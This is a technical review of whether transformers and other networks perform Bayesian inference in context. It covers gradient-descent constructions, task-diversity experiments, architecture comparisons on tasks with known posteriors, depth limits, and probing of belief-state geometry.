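w·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a linear attention layer can compute this sum exactly. The layer scores each example by the product of its xᵢ with the query's x, multiplies the score by yᵢ, and adds up the results. Linear attention is standard transformer attention without the softmax, the function that turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

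In their construction, the layer also replaces each stored yᵢ with the error left by the new w, yᵢ − w·xᵢ. A second layer of the same kind then fits these errors, which amounts to another gradient step from where the first one ended. A stack of K layers can thus take K steps, which are internal steps because they all use the same examples. But a network could also compute the first layer's sum one example at a time, keeping a running total of the terms yᵢxᵢ in its memory, and each addition would then be an evidence step.

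*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more elaborate construction, in which several transformer layers together take one gradient step with weight decay, an extra term that pulls w toward zero. Von Oswald and colleagues objected that it wasn't clear whether training ever produces the transformer weights this construction requires.

To test their construction, they trained a single linear layer on noiseless problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. Its loss equalled that of one gradient step, and its predictions were almost the same, even for inputs scaled differently from those in training. The trained weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that leave the output unchanged. This is unusually direct evidence about a mechanism, but *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*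 (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved that such a layer can't do better than one gradient step. So the match shows that training found the best solution available to a very restricted network, but doesn't show that a richer network would learn gradient descent.

More complex networks seem to use procedures more elaborate than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that stacks of several layers outperform it because they also transform the inputs to correct for the curvature of the error, which varies by direction. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reports a similar adjustment. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) cites a study by Fu and others that attributes higher-order methods, which use curvature as well as slope, to transformers. Each refinement widens the range of procedures that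 "gradient descent" covers, so the description rules out less.

Extending the result to trained language models is a larger step still, because a language model keeps the softmax, receives x and y as separate tokens, and has no stated error to minimize. Von Oswald and colleagues address the second difference with evidence that early layers combine the tokens into the form that later layers need. They conjecture that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expect their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reports that another group went further, pointing out the correspondence between linear attention and gradient descent and claiming that transformers perform implicit fine-tuning. The same paper questions whether ordinary self-attention is enough for in-context learning in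 general tasks. The correspondence shows only what an attention layer could compute, so it is much weaker evidence than the weight-by-weight match in the one-layer experiment.

### Few training tasks and many

The most influential evidence against a Bayesian description came from a study of which prior a transformer acquires. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used regression problems in eight dimensions, with up to 16 examples per prompt and noise of variance 0.25 in every y. Before training, they drew M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution, and each training prompt used one of them. They varied M while keeping training fixed at 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each.

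They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian calculations. One has a prior that gives equal probability to each of the M training vectors and none to anything else. It weights each training vector w by

exp[−Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / (2 × 0.25)]

and averages them. By the squared-error counterpart of the log-loss theorem, this predictor has the lowest expected error on the training tasks, so training rewards the transformer for imitating it. The other calculation is ridge regression,

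ŵ = (XᵀX + 0.25 I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs of the examples, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression gives the posterior mean when w could be any vector from the normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of the Bayesian predictor with the training prior. It was optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer's predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. The Bayesian predictor's do too, because a large sample of vectors resembles the distribution it came from, but the transformer matched ridge regression with far fewer tasks.

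Raventós and colleagues then added training prompts without adding tasks. With fewer than 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, this made the transformer specialize in the tasks it saw, roughly as one would expect. With more than 2¹⁵ (32,768), it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though a lower training error was possible. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks and stayed there when they trained the model for four times as long, so too little training is not an obvious explanation.

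The researchers tested whether the transformer had only a blurred memory of the training vectors because there were too many. They replaced each training vector in the prior with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred Bayesian model. The researchers concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning.

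### Two slopes and one example

A one-dimensional problem with two training tasks shows how much the two predictions can differ. Suppose the slope in training is −1 or +1, each half the time, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5, with noise variance 0.25.

The Bayesian with the training prior asks which of the two slopes better explains the example. A slope of +1 misses it by 0.5 and a slope of −1 by 1.5, so the likelihoods have the ratio

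exp(−0.5²/0.5) / exp(−1.5²/0.5) = exp(4) ≈ 54.6

The posterior probability of +1 is 54.6/55.6 = 0.982, so the expected slope is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. Ridge regression, with its N(0, 1) prior, gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40. The example alone gives a slope of 0.5. The narrow prior raises this estimate toward +1, the nearest slope it allows, and the broad prior lowers it toward zero.

The table adds two more prompts and, for comparison, a single gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 0.8.

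| Examples in the prompt | Prior of two slopes | Ridge regression | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| x = 1, y = 0.5, ten times | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| x = 2, y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.60 |

The last two columns agree on the first prompt and would agree for any other value of y, so an experimenter who always used one example with x = 1 couldn't tell the two procedures apart. Their predictions differ when the number of examples or the size of x changes. Ridge regression relies less on its prior as examples accumulate, whereas one gradient step on the average error gives the same answer after ten identical examples as after one. The gradient step also overshoots badly when x is large, because the error is steeper but the learning rate stays the same.

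Further gradient steps on the first prompt take the slope to 0.48, then 0.496, and eventually 0.5, which fits the example exactly. With weight decay of the right strength, the steps end at the posterior mean (0.40), as they do in the Kalman filter example.

### Ridge regression as a Bayesian answer

The findings of Raventós and colleagues can still be read as Bayesian, because ridge regression is itself exactly Bayesian under a prior over all slopes, not only those in training. On this reading, a transformer trained on many tasks still updates by Bayes' rule, but with that broader prior. One of their own results supports this. When they drew the training vectors from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a normal one, the transformer learned the optimal estimator for that distribution, which is not ridge regression. A network that ran ridge regression regardless of its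 training data would not have learned that estimator.

The reply does not explain why a network would acquire a prior that makes its training loss worse. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, attribute this to a trade-off between fit and complexity. They compare a memorizing predictor M, whose prior contains only the training tasks, with a generalizing predictor G, whose prior is the whole distribution the tasks came from. M fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, while G needs only a short formula. If simpler solutions have a higher prior probability, a learner should begin with G and switch to M once it has seen enough training data for M's better fit to outweigh its extra complexity.

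In their model, the network's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts, and the weight on M is its posterior probability after training. After N steps of training on D tasks, the log odds of M against G are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is. The last term penalises M's extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data and comparing the file sizes. They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformer's behaviour.

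The researchers tested the model on linear regression, classification, and a task in which the network is given balls drawn from one of D urns and must predict the next ball. They fitted the model's three parameters on some combinations of N and D, then used it to predict the transformer's forecasts on those combinations and others. On average, the model explained 97% of the variance in linear regression. Agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the rank correlation for the urns was 0.97. The model also predicted that the time before a network switches from generalizing to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments confirmed this.

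This makes the threshold depend on training time. With many tasks, the penalty is large and ΔL is small, so the network switches to memorizing very late, or never if the two predictors give practically the same forecasts. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drifted slowly toward memorizing even with many tasks, which contradicts the claim that above the threshold more training only brings them closer to generalizing. The model also fits the finding that larger networks memorize more, since the fitted β was smaller in wider networks, which corresponds to a weaker penalty on complexity.

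The account is less strictly Bayesian than its name, a "hierarchical Bayesian framework", might suggest. If M and G were fixed hypotheses, each new training sequence would add the same amount to the log odds on average, so the total would grow in proportion to N. In the model, the total grows more slowly, in proportion to N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues took that form from observed learning curves, not from Bayes' rule.

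The weights also don't change with the prompt. Suppose that training leaves M with a probability of 0.25 in the two-slope problem. After ten examples with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the formula gives a slope of 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 0.49 = 0.62. But someone unsure whether the slope came from the pair or from the normal distribution would also treat the examples as evidence about which it was. Ten outputs of 0.5 are far more probable under the normal distribution, so her probability for the pair would fall below 0.01 and her estimate would be 0.49. The published fits can't show which method a transformer follows on unfamiliar tasks, because they use sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues name new tasks as an important next step.

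Two competing predictors may also be too few. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that a network can solve either from its weights or from its context. In-context learning appeared and later gave way to a hybrid strategy that used both weights and context. The paper also found that the strategies may help each other develop as well as compete.

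Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. This is reasonable, but one could object that some set of assumptions will always be found under which it is Bayesian.

### Whether any prior will do

The complaint is easy to illustrate. Suppose a network sees x = 1 and y = 0.5 and predicts a slope of 0.7, which matches neither prior in the table. A Bayesian with a normal prior of mean 1.5 and variance 1 would predict exactly that:

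(0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.7

An observer who may choose the prior after seeing the prediction can't lose, at least with one prediction to explain.

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) gives a general condition for when observed beliefs rule out Bayesian updating. Molavi imagines an analyst studying a large group of people who share a prior and each receive a private signal. The analyst sees the prior and the whole distribution of posteriors, but not what the people expected the signals to be. The beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is some constant c such that, for every event, the average posterior probability is at most c times the prior probability.

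This condition excludes very little. With finitely many possibilities, it only forbids the group from giving positive probability to something it had considered impossible. If everyone starts with a positive probability for every possibility, the condition allows any distribution of posteriors.

Molavi's example translates directly to coins. Everyone gives a probability of 0.5 that a coin is biased. After the signals, a quarter of the group has moved to 0.8 and the rest are certain that it is biased. The average belief has risen from 0.5 to 0.95 and nobody's has fallen, which looks like a plain violation of the martingale property. But suppose they had all expected a third signal with probability 0.4375, one that would have proved the coin fair. Their joint probabilities could then have been these:

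| | Signal leading to 0.8 | Signal leading to 1 | Signal that never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin biased | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin fair | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, as the prior requires, and the first column gives 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8. Everyone updated correctly and was wrong only about how often each signal occurs.

Whether the updates can be modelled as Bayesian therefore depends on what the analyst may assume about those expectations. Molavi proves that if people have correct beliefs about the frequency of signals, the martingale property is the only restriction. If they may be wrong about the frequencies but can't expect signals that never occur, the prior has to lie between the posteriors. This group fails that test because its prior, 0.5, is below both posteriors, 0.8 and 1. For quantities without limits, such as a slope that could be any number, Molavi (2025),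 in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, adds that the posteriors can't have heavier tails than the prior, which means they can't give far more probability to extreme values.

Networks are easier to test than Molavi's group. An experimenter can give the same network many different prompts from the same starting state, and can choose the noise, which determines how likely each observation is under each slope. Once the noise is fixed, the claim that the network updates as a Bayesian can fail even if it allows any prior over slopes. With x = 1, a larger y always raises the odds of a steeper slope against a shallower one, so the posterior mean can't fall as y rises. If the network predicts a slope of 0.7 after y = 0.5 and 0.3 after y = 1, no prior explains both. The order of the examples also can't matter if the slope is constant and the noise is independent. A defender can still reply that the network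 updates as if the noise were of another kind or the slope drifted, but then has to predict something new from that assumption.

A Bayesian description is better tested when its prior is fixed in advance than when the description is chosen afterwards. Raventós and colleagues fixed both of their priors before training, so a match with either one over many prompts, with nothing left to adjust, is evidence about the network's forecasts. But neither prior predicted where the transformer would change from one to the other, and calling it Bayesian on both sides of the change adds nothing unless the change is also explained. Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation that could have failed on the combinations of training time and number of tasks they left out of the fit.

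When the experimenter can't fix a prior, as with language models trained on ordinary text, the network's own forecasts can partly substitute for one. Before the evidence arrives, the experimenter can elicit the network's probability for each possible observation and the conclusion it would give after each. These replies supply the table that Molavi's analyst had to invent. The analyst can then include a signal that never occurred only if the network's forecasts had listed it.

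## Which architectures can carry out a Bayesian update

All of these views assume that the network can carry out the update, but whether it can depends on its architecture. The most direct test is to train several architectures on the same artificial problem and compare their forecasts with the exact posterior predictive, as Agarwal and colleagues do in the May 2026 version of their paper. They chose tasks for which one can calculate the correct forecast at every step. Each training sequence comes from a newly drawn case, and there are too many possible cases for a network to succeed by memorizing them.

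### Tasks with a known posterior

In the bijection task, a computer draws a random one-to-one mapping from 20 input symbols to 20 output symbols. It shows the network one pair at a time, and the network has to predict each output before seeing it. All 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings are equally likely at the start. A Bayesian rules out every mapping that conflicts with a pair she has seen, which leaves all the unused outputs equally probable. Her forecast of the kth output therefore has an entropy of log₂(20 − k + 1) bits, which falls from 4.32 bits at the first pair to 1 bit at the nineteenth, when two outputs remain.

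The filtering task uses hidden Markov models (HMMs) that produce one symbol per step. They have five hidden states, while the swapped coins are an HMM with two. The computer draws new transition and symbol probabilities for every sequence and encodes them in a ten-token header. The network has to read the header and apply the filtering equation with those probabilities after every symbol.

In associative recall, the network reads a list of cue-target pairs and must then name the targets of a few of the cues. The list has 16 pairs in one passage of the paper and 64 in another.

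Agarwal and colleagues trained and compared a transformer, an LSTM, Mamba and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mamba is a newer recurrent design whose state changes linearly at each step, with coefficients that depend on the current input. An MLP is a plain stack of layers without attention or recurrence. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference in bits between the entropy of the network's forecast and the exact entropy.

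| Architecture | Bijection error | Filtering error | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | no figure |

Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so the researchers also compared whole distributions for the transformer and found that they agreed closely. Renaming the hidden states in the header didn't affect the transformer's accuracy, as one would expect if it filters with the probabilities given there.

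A second transformer of about the same size, tuned for filtering, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times lower than that of the transformer in the table. Mamba's twofold lead in the filtering column is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two architectures.

The tuned transformer was trained on 20-step sequences. On longer ones its error grew smoothly, to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50, with no jump after step 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the network learned a general step-by-step procedure. A version they trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 at 50. A network can therefore score almost perfectly at the training length and still fail on longer sequences.

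### Three abilities and one training procedure

Agarwal and colleagues explain the table by dividing Bayesian inference into three abilities. A network accumulates evidence when it updates a belief about something that stays the same, such as the bias of a single coin. It transports a belief when it adjusts that belief for changes in the hidden state, as with the swapped coins. It retrieves by content when it finds the earlier item that matches the current one, which matters if it can't predict which evidence it will need. They conclude that transformers have all three abilities, Mamba lacks full retrieval, LSTMs can only accumulate evidence, and MLPs have none of the three.

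The paper calls this a "structural theorem" but gives no proof. The conclusion rests on the scores above, which come from one training procedure per task. It later says that the results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, not the limits of what it can do. It also mentions that a special initialization improves Mamba's copying.

The three abilities help describe what a problem demands, but the tasks don't separate them well. Bijection never requires weighing one piece of evidence against another, because each pair removes an output from the list. Recall involves no uncertainty. The filtering task requires retrieval as well as transport, because the network has to find the relevant probabilities in the header at every step.

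The MLP's scores are the least informative. Agarwal and colleagues write in one place that the MLP receives the whole context for every prediction, and in another that it processes each position independently. If the second description is right, the MLP never received the evidence. Its score on the bijection task is consistent with that. The task description says that inputs never repeat, but some of the paper's results include repeated inputs. If the test drew 19 inputs at random and allowed repeats, a network that always gave all 20 outputs equal probability would be off by 1.85 bits on average, which is the MLP's score. If the LSTM was tested the same way, its error of 0.009 bits means that it retrieved the outputs of repeated inputs by content.

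An MLP would need only one layer to solve the bijection task if it were given the whole context and there were no repeats. The layer could count how often each output has appeared and subtract a large multiple of that count from the output's score, so the unused outputs would share nearly all the probability equally. The table is therefore poor evidence that feedforward networks can't compute a posterior.

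### Probabilities in the weights or in the prompt

The LSTM's failure at filtering is more surprising, because a belief state of five probabilities fits easily into 256 units. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters* (2022) gives conditions under which a recurrent network can approximate the optimal filter indefinitely to any desired accuracy. Foucault and Meyniel's network of 11 units came close to the exact filter in practice.

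Their network learned a single process, however, while the LSTM had to read new transition probabilities in every sequence. The swapped coins show why this is harder. Let p be the probability that the last coin was biased, and s the probability of a swap. The probability that the next coin is biased is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + s − 2ps

Suppose a hidden state has two possible values and switches between them with probability s at each step. If the first value has probability p now, its probability at the next step, before any new observation, is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. If s is always 0.1, this equals 0.8p + 0.1, and training can store both constants in the weights. If s differs between sequences, the network has to keep s in its activations and multiply it by p at every step. With five hidden states, there are 25 such products per step. An LSTM can multiply two activations through its gates,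 but training has to find weights that bring the right pairs together.

An earlier comparison on fixed processes instead favoured a recurrent network over transformers. In *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) generated five million training sequences of 120 steps from a single HMM or related process. They trained networks to output either the exact belief state or a forecast of the next observation. A recurrent network with one layer of simple units kept its error below 0.05 at the full length on every task. It learned faster than transformers of one to seven layers and was never less accurate. On one process, which rarely reveals its hidden state, the transformers failed even on short sequences. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still cites this study as evidence of a limit on transformers.

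The most likely explanation for the opposite rankings is that one experiment fixed the probabilities and the other changed them in every sequence. Training the same LSTM on one fixed process would test this directly. The experiments also differ in other ways. For example, the LSTM had nine layers, which may have made it harder to train. Recurrence itself is not the obstacle, because Mamba is also recurrent and had low error when given the same headers.

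### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the bijection and filtering tasks, the kind of rule behind the data is always the same, and the network only has to infer the details. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the kind of rule uncertain too. In one task, half the sequences come from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15. The other half come from a rotation, which adds the same number c to every input, wrapping around to 0 after 15.

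The first pair determines c, so the second output is certain under a rotation but has a probability of 1/15 under an arbitrary mapping. If the second pair fits the rotation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.938. A third fitting pair raises it to 0.995. An arbitrary mapping could also have produced these pairs, but it was less likely to because it allows far more possibilities.

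A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this task with an error of 0.12 bits when each symbol always stood for the same number. When the researchers renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied a header that gave their order, the error rose to 1.28 bits. A network that only ruled out outputs already used, and never considered rotations, would have an error of about 1.27 bits, so the transformer seems to have learned nothing about rotations. Increasing its size to 316 million weights reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. But when the researchers used the same random names in every sequence, the error fell to 0.009 bits.

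A transformer trained only to translate names into numbers did so perfectly, so reading the header was not the problem. Another, trained to translate a name, add c and translate the result back, was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This resembles the LSTM's failure at filtering, since in both cases the network couldn't perform the required operation on newly supplied information. Transformers could do this in the filtering task but not here, so attention doesn't guarantee the ability.

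Dalal and colleagues also tested rules that one can recognize without arithmetic. An involution pairs the symbols, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. To recognize one, a network only has to detect that the current input appeared earlier as an output. A 3-cycle mapping groups the symbols in threes, so a maps to b, b to c, and c back to a. The table gives the errors in bits.

| Kinds of rule | Symbols with fixed meanings | Symbols renamed in every sequence |
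|---|---|---|
| Rotation or any mapping | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by c (modulo 17) or any mapping | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involution or any mapping | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involution or 3-cycle mapping | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| ax + b (modulo 17) or any mapping | 1.11 | no figure |

Renaming the symbols made no difference to the involutions and 3-cycles. Comparing the two is especially informative because neither kind is a special case of the other, so a network can't succeed just by preferring the narrower kind until something contradicts it. The transformer's implied probability for the correct kind was within 0.001 of the exact value on average.

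The failure with ax + b persisted in a network with 25 million weights. Dalal and colleagues suggest that training can't find a way to recognize such functions because working out a from two pairs requires division, which takes too many successive operations. But there are only 272 such functions, so a network could store them all, check them against the pairs in parallel, and rule out those that don't fit, which takes very few successive operations. So it is more likely that training missed a solution than that the architecture lacks one. The researchers leave that possibility open, and did not try the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations.

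They also gave the involution task to five older language models. The models' forecasts became more certain as evidence accumulated, but their entropies were off by 0.55 to 1.07 bits. This is not a clean test of updating, because the prompt described the function only as a bijection and the models weren't told that half the functions were involutions. A model that updated perfectly from a low prior for involutions would also have scored badly.

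### A condition equivalent to Bayes' rule

One recent theorem appears to make all this testing unnecessary for transformers. Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, proves that a transformer block computes the exact posterior if it meets a certain condition. Write u(H | x) for the probability that the block's update gives to hypothesis H after observation x. In the simplest case, the condition is that for every H and x,

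P(x) · u(H | x) = P(H) · P(x | H)

Dividing both sides of the condition by P(x) gives Bayes' rule, so the condition already contains the conclusion. A lookup table with the right entries would also satisfy it.

The proof doesn't depend on how attention works. In Yang's construction, attention and the other layers together define the likelihood, P(x | H), and the update is a separate component. Yang also proves that attention weights sum to one, but acknowledges that this is not enough to establish the condition. Yang says that whether any trained transformer meets the condition is an empirical question.

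### What one pass cannot compute

There are firmer theoretical results about what a transformer of fixed depth cannot do on long inputs. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the input is a list of instructions that each rearrange them. The task is to say where each cup ends up.

One can follow the instructions one at a time. One can also combine neighbouring instructions into single rearrangements, combine the results in pairs, and so on. With this second method, eight instructions take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. A network of fixed depth would need a method whose number of rounds doesn't grow with the list. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such method exists for the kind of circuit that describes a fixed-depth transformer. (Formally, they conjecture that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.)

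Tracking the cups is a special case of filtering, one without uncertainty, so Hu and colleagues conclude that, if the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can closely approximate the belief states of every HMM on sequences of arbitrary length.

Repeating a block of layers in a loop removes this limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with fixed weights can solve problems like the cups at any length if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length. To solve the same problems, chain of thought needs a number of written tokens that grows faster than the logarithm, and widening the network instead would require width that grows faster than any power of the length. In the paper's training experiments, the depth that networks needed also grew with the logarithm of the length.

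An ordinary transformer can still handle inputs up to some length, since one can unroll a loop with a fixed number of passes. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols and 80 layers for 440,000. Their construction guarantees these lengths, but a better one might handle longer inputs.

Many filtering problems stay well below the limit because old evidence loses its relevance. With the swapped coins, every possible swap shrinks the difference between two starting beliefs, measured in log odds, by at least a fifth. After 20 flips, at most about 1% of the difference is left, so a network can forecast well from recent flips alone. When Hu and colleagues trained transformers on HMMs with randomly chosen probabilities, the depth needed did not depend on the length of the sequence. On most of the processes they tested where old observations stay relevant, as with the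 cups, each extra layer roughly doubled the sequence length a transformer could handle.

Combining steps in pairs also works when the beliefs are uncertain. The update for each observation multiplies the belief state by a matrix and rescales the result to sum to one, so one can multiply the matrices in pairs and rescale once at the end. Hu and colleagues construct a transformer that multiplies the matrices for T observations in about log₂ T layers and rescales in further layers. If the hidden state changes at random, their construction also needs numbers whose precision grows in proportion to T, because the products become exponentially small before the rescaling.

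### Loops, written steps and exact posteriors

Feeding a result back as input also extends what a shallow network can do. Hu and colleagues had three- and four-layer transformers reuse their own output every eight steps. The networks could then handle sequences of 60 steps, far longer than they could handle before.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that a looped network can perform many independent operations in one pass, so it needs only as many passes as the longest sequence of operations that depend on one another. Chain of thought writes one result at a time, and their construction for it takes about one step per operation. For example, combining eight instructions in pairs until one remains takes seven operations, which means about seven written steps but only three passes of a loop. Their proofs allow a different network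 for each input length, so they don't guarantee that one network would work at every length.

Neither kind of step makes every posterior feasible to compute. Suppose a patient's symptoms could come from any combination of 50 conditions. Each of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations has a weight equal to its prior probability times its likelihood. The posterior probability of one condition is the total weight of the combinations that include it, divided by the total weight of all combinations. Computing these totals is a kind of counting problem, and exact counting is intractable in general.

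A model may still be able to approximate the posterior. If it can draw combinations in proportion to their weights, it can draw 1,000 and report the share that include the condition, which will usually be within about three percentage points of the exact posterior. Xu and Sato prove that chain of thought can carry out randomized approximations of this kind for some problems that are too hard for a loop to solve exactly without random draws. The draws contain no evidence about the patient, but they reduce the computation needed to estimate the posterior. Xu and Sato's comparison allows only chain of thought to use randomness, so a loop that received random numbers might have the same advantage.

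No network can be expected to reach the exact posterior on large problems of this sort. When a network's answer differs from the exact posterior, the cause may be limited computation or a mistaken way of using the evidence, and the size of the difference alone isn't enough to tell which.

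## Whether networks hold beliefs internally and use them

Researchers can find out why a network's answer differs from the exact posterior by studying its internal activity with probes and with interventions that change that activity. The middle layers might represent the right posterior and the later layers misuse it, or the later layers might correctly use a posterior that was already wrong.

### Reading a belief and changing it

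A linear probe is ordinary regression. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which she can calculate the correct belief b, records the activity a at some layer, and finds the weights W and constants c that give the smallest error in

b ≈ Wa + c

She then checks the fit on inputs she held back. If the error is still small, a weighted sum of the activity is enough to recover the belief.

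A probe may recover a belief from a weighted sum of a network's activity that the network itself never computes. Suppose two units both encode the log odds that a coin is biased, and the next layer reads only the second. A probe on the first unit recovers the log odds perfectly, but changing that unit has no effect on the forecast. In general, if the output is a weighted sum v·a of the activity a, then moving the activity a distance m in direction d changes the output by m(v·d). This change is zero whenever d is at right angles to v, no matter how well the activity's position along d predicts the belief.

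Interventions can also mislead, because the altered activity may be unlike anything that arises in normal use, and the output may change only because the network malfunctions. A good experiment therefore compares the intervention with a random change of the same size, and checks that the output moves to the value implied by the belief the intervention was meant to create.

### A fractal in a transformer

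The best-known probing result concerns Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C, one for each state. In one parameter setting, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol for the state it is now in with probability 0.6, or each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2.

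An ideal observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. After seeing an A, she raises her probability for state 1, which favours A, to 0.6. Allowing for a possible change of state lowers this to 0.48, and seeing a second A raises it to 0.735. Her three probabilities add up to 1, so they define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

The points she can reach form a fractal. Each symbol moves every possible belief toward one corner, so the beliefs that follow an A form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole set. That copy contains three smaller copies, one for each symbol that might have come before the A, and so on.

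Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They then fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the ideal observer's beliefs. The probe identified a plane in the layer's activity on which the points formed very nearly the same fractal as those beliefs do.

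The researchers ran several controls because a probe with 64 inputs might be able to produce almost any shape. When they shuffled which belief was paired with which input sequence, the target fractal stayed the same, but the probe mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. A probe fitted on 20% of the data still recovered the fractal from the other 80%. The shape also emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the transformer's predictions improved.

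These controls show that the fractal is in the transformer's activity, but Mess3 is a poor test of whether the transformer represents more than its forecast of the next symbol. With the parameters above, the next symbol is A with probability 0.26 + 0.22p, where p is the probability of state 1. The forecast therefore determines the belief, so any accurate predictor contains enough information to recover the belief.

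A second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle she started can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the transformer's represented beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). So this transformer represented distinctions that don't affect the forecast for the next bit but may affect later forecasts, as one would expect from the earlier argument about sufficient statistics.

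For this process, the probe failed on every individual layer and succeeded only when given the activity of all the layers together. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a belief is absent. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly, but from which a linear probe can't recover the beliefs at all. Gradient descent happened to find a solution from which a linear probe could recover them.

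Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the beliefs, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the transformer uses them for Bayesian updating.

The theoretical argument is stronger for recurrent networks, because their current state has to contain all the information they have about the past. Shai and colleagues cite a June 2024 report by Keenan Pepper that found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on these processes. Foucault and Meyniel's intervention is better evidence that networks use their internal beliefs, though it concerned the precision of an estimate and not a full set of probabilities over hidden states.

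### How attention combines evidence in parallel

Exact filtering is sequential because each belief depends on the one before, but an attention layer processes all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how a single-layer transformer handles this difference. The layer consists of attention followed by an MLP that works on each position separately. The activity after the MLP matched the fractal of exact beliefs, but the activity between attention and the MLP formed a different fractal.

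They explain the intermediate shape with a formula for the best that attention can do if it treats each symbol separately:

belief in state s = P(s) + Σₙ [P(s | symbol n steps back) − P(s)]

It starts from the belief without evidence and adds a correction for each symbol so far, calculated as if that symbol were the only one. In the example above, an A at the current position adds 0.267 to the probability of state 1. The correction is multiplied by 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 for each step further back, because the process may have changed state since then. The table compares this sum with the exact belief after a run of A's.

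| Symbols seen | Exact probability of state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAA | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a long run of A's | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overcounts because successive A's partly repeat the same information about the state, and attention adds each one at full strength.

The trained weights fit this account closely. The attention weights fell by roughly the predicted factor with each step back in the sequence and hardly depended on which symbols it contained. The vectors that attention added for A, B and C pointed toward the three corners of a triangle.

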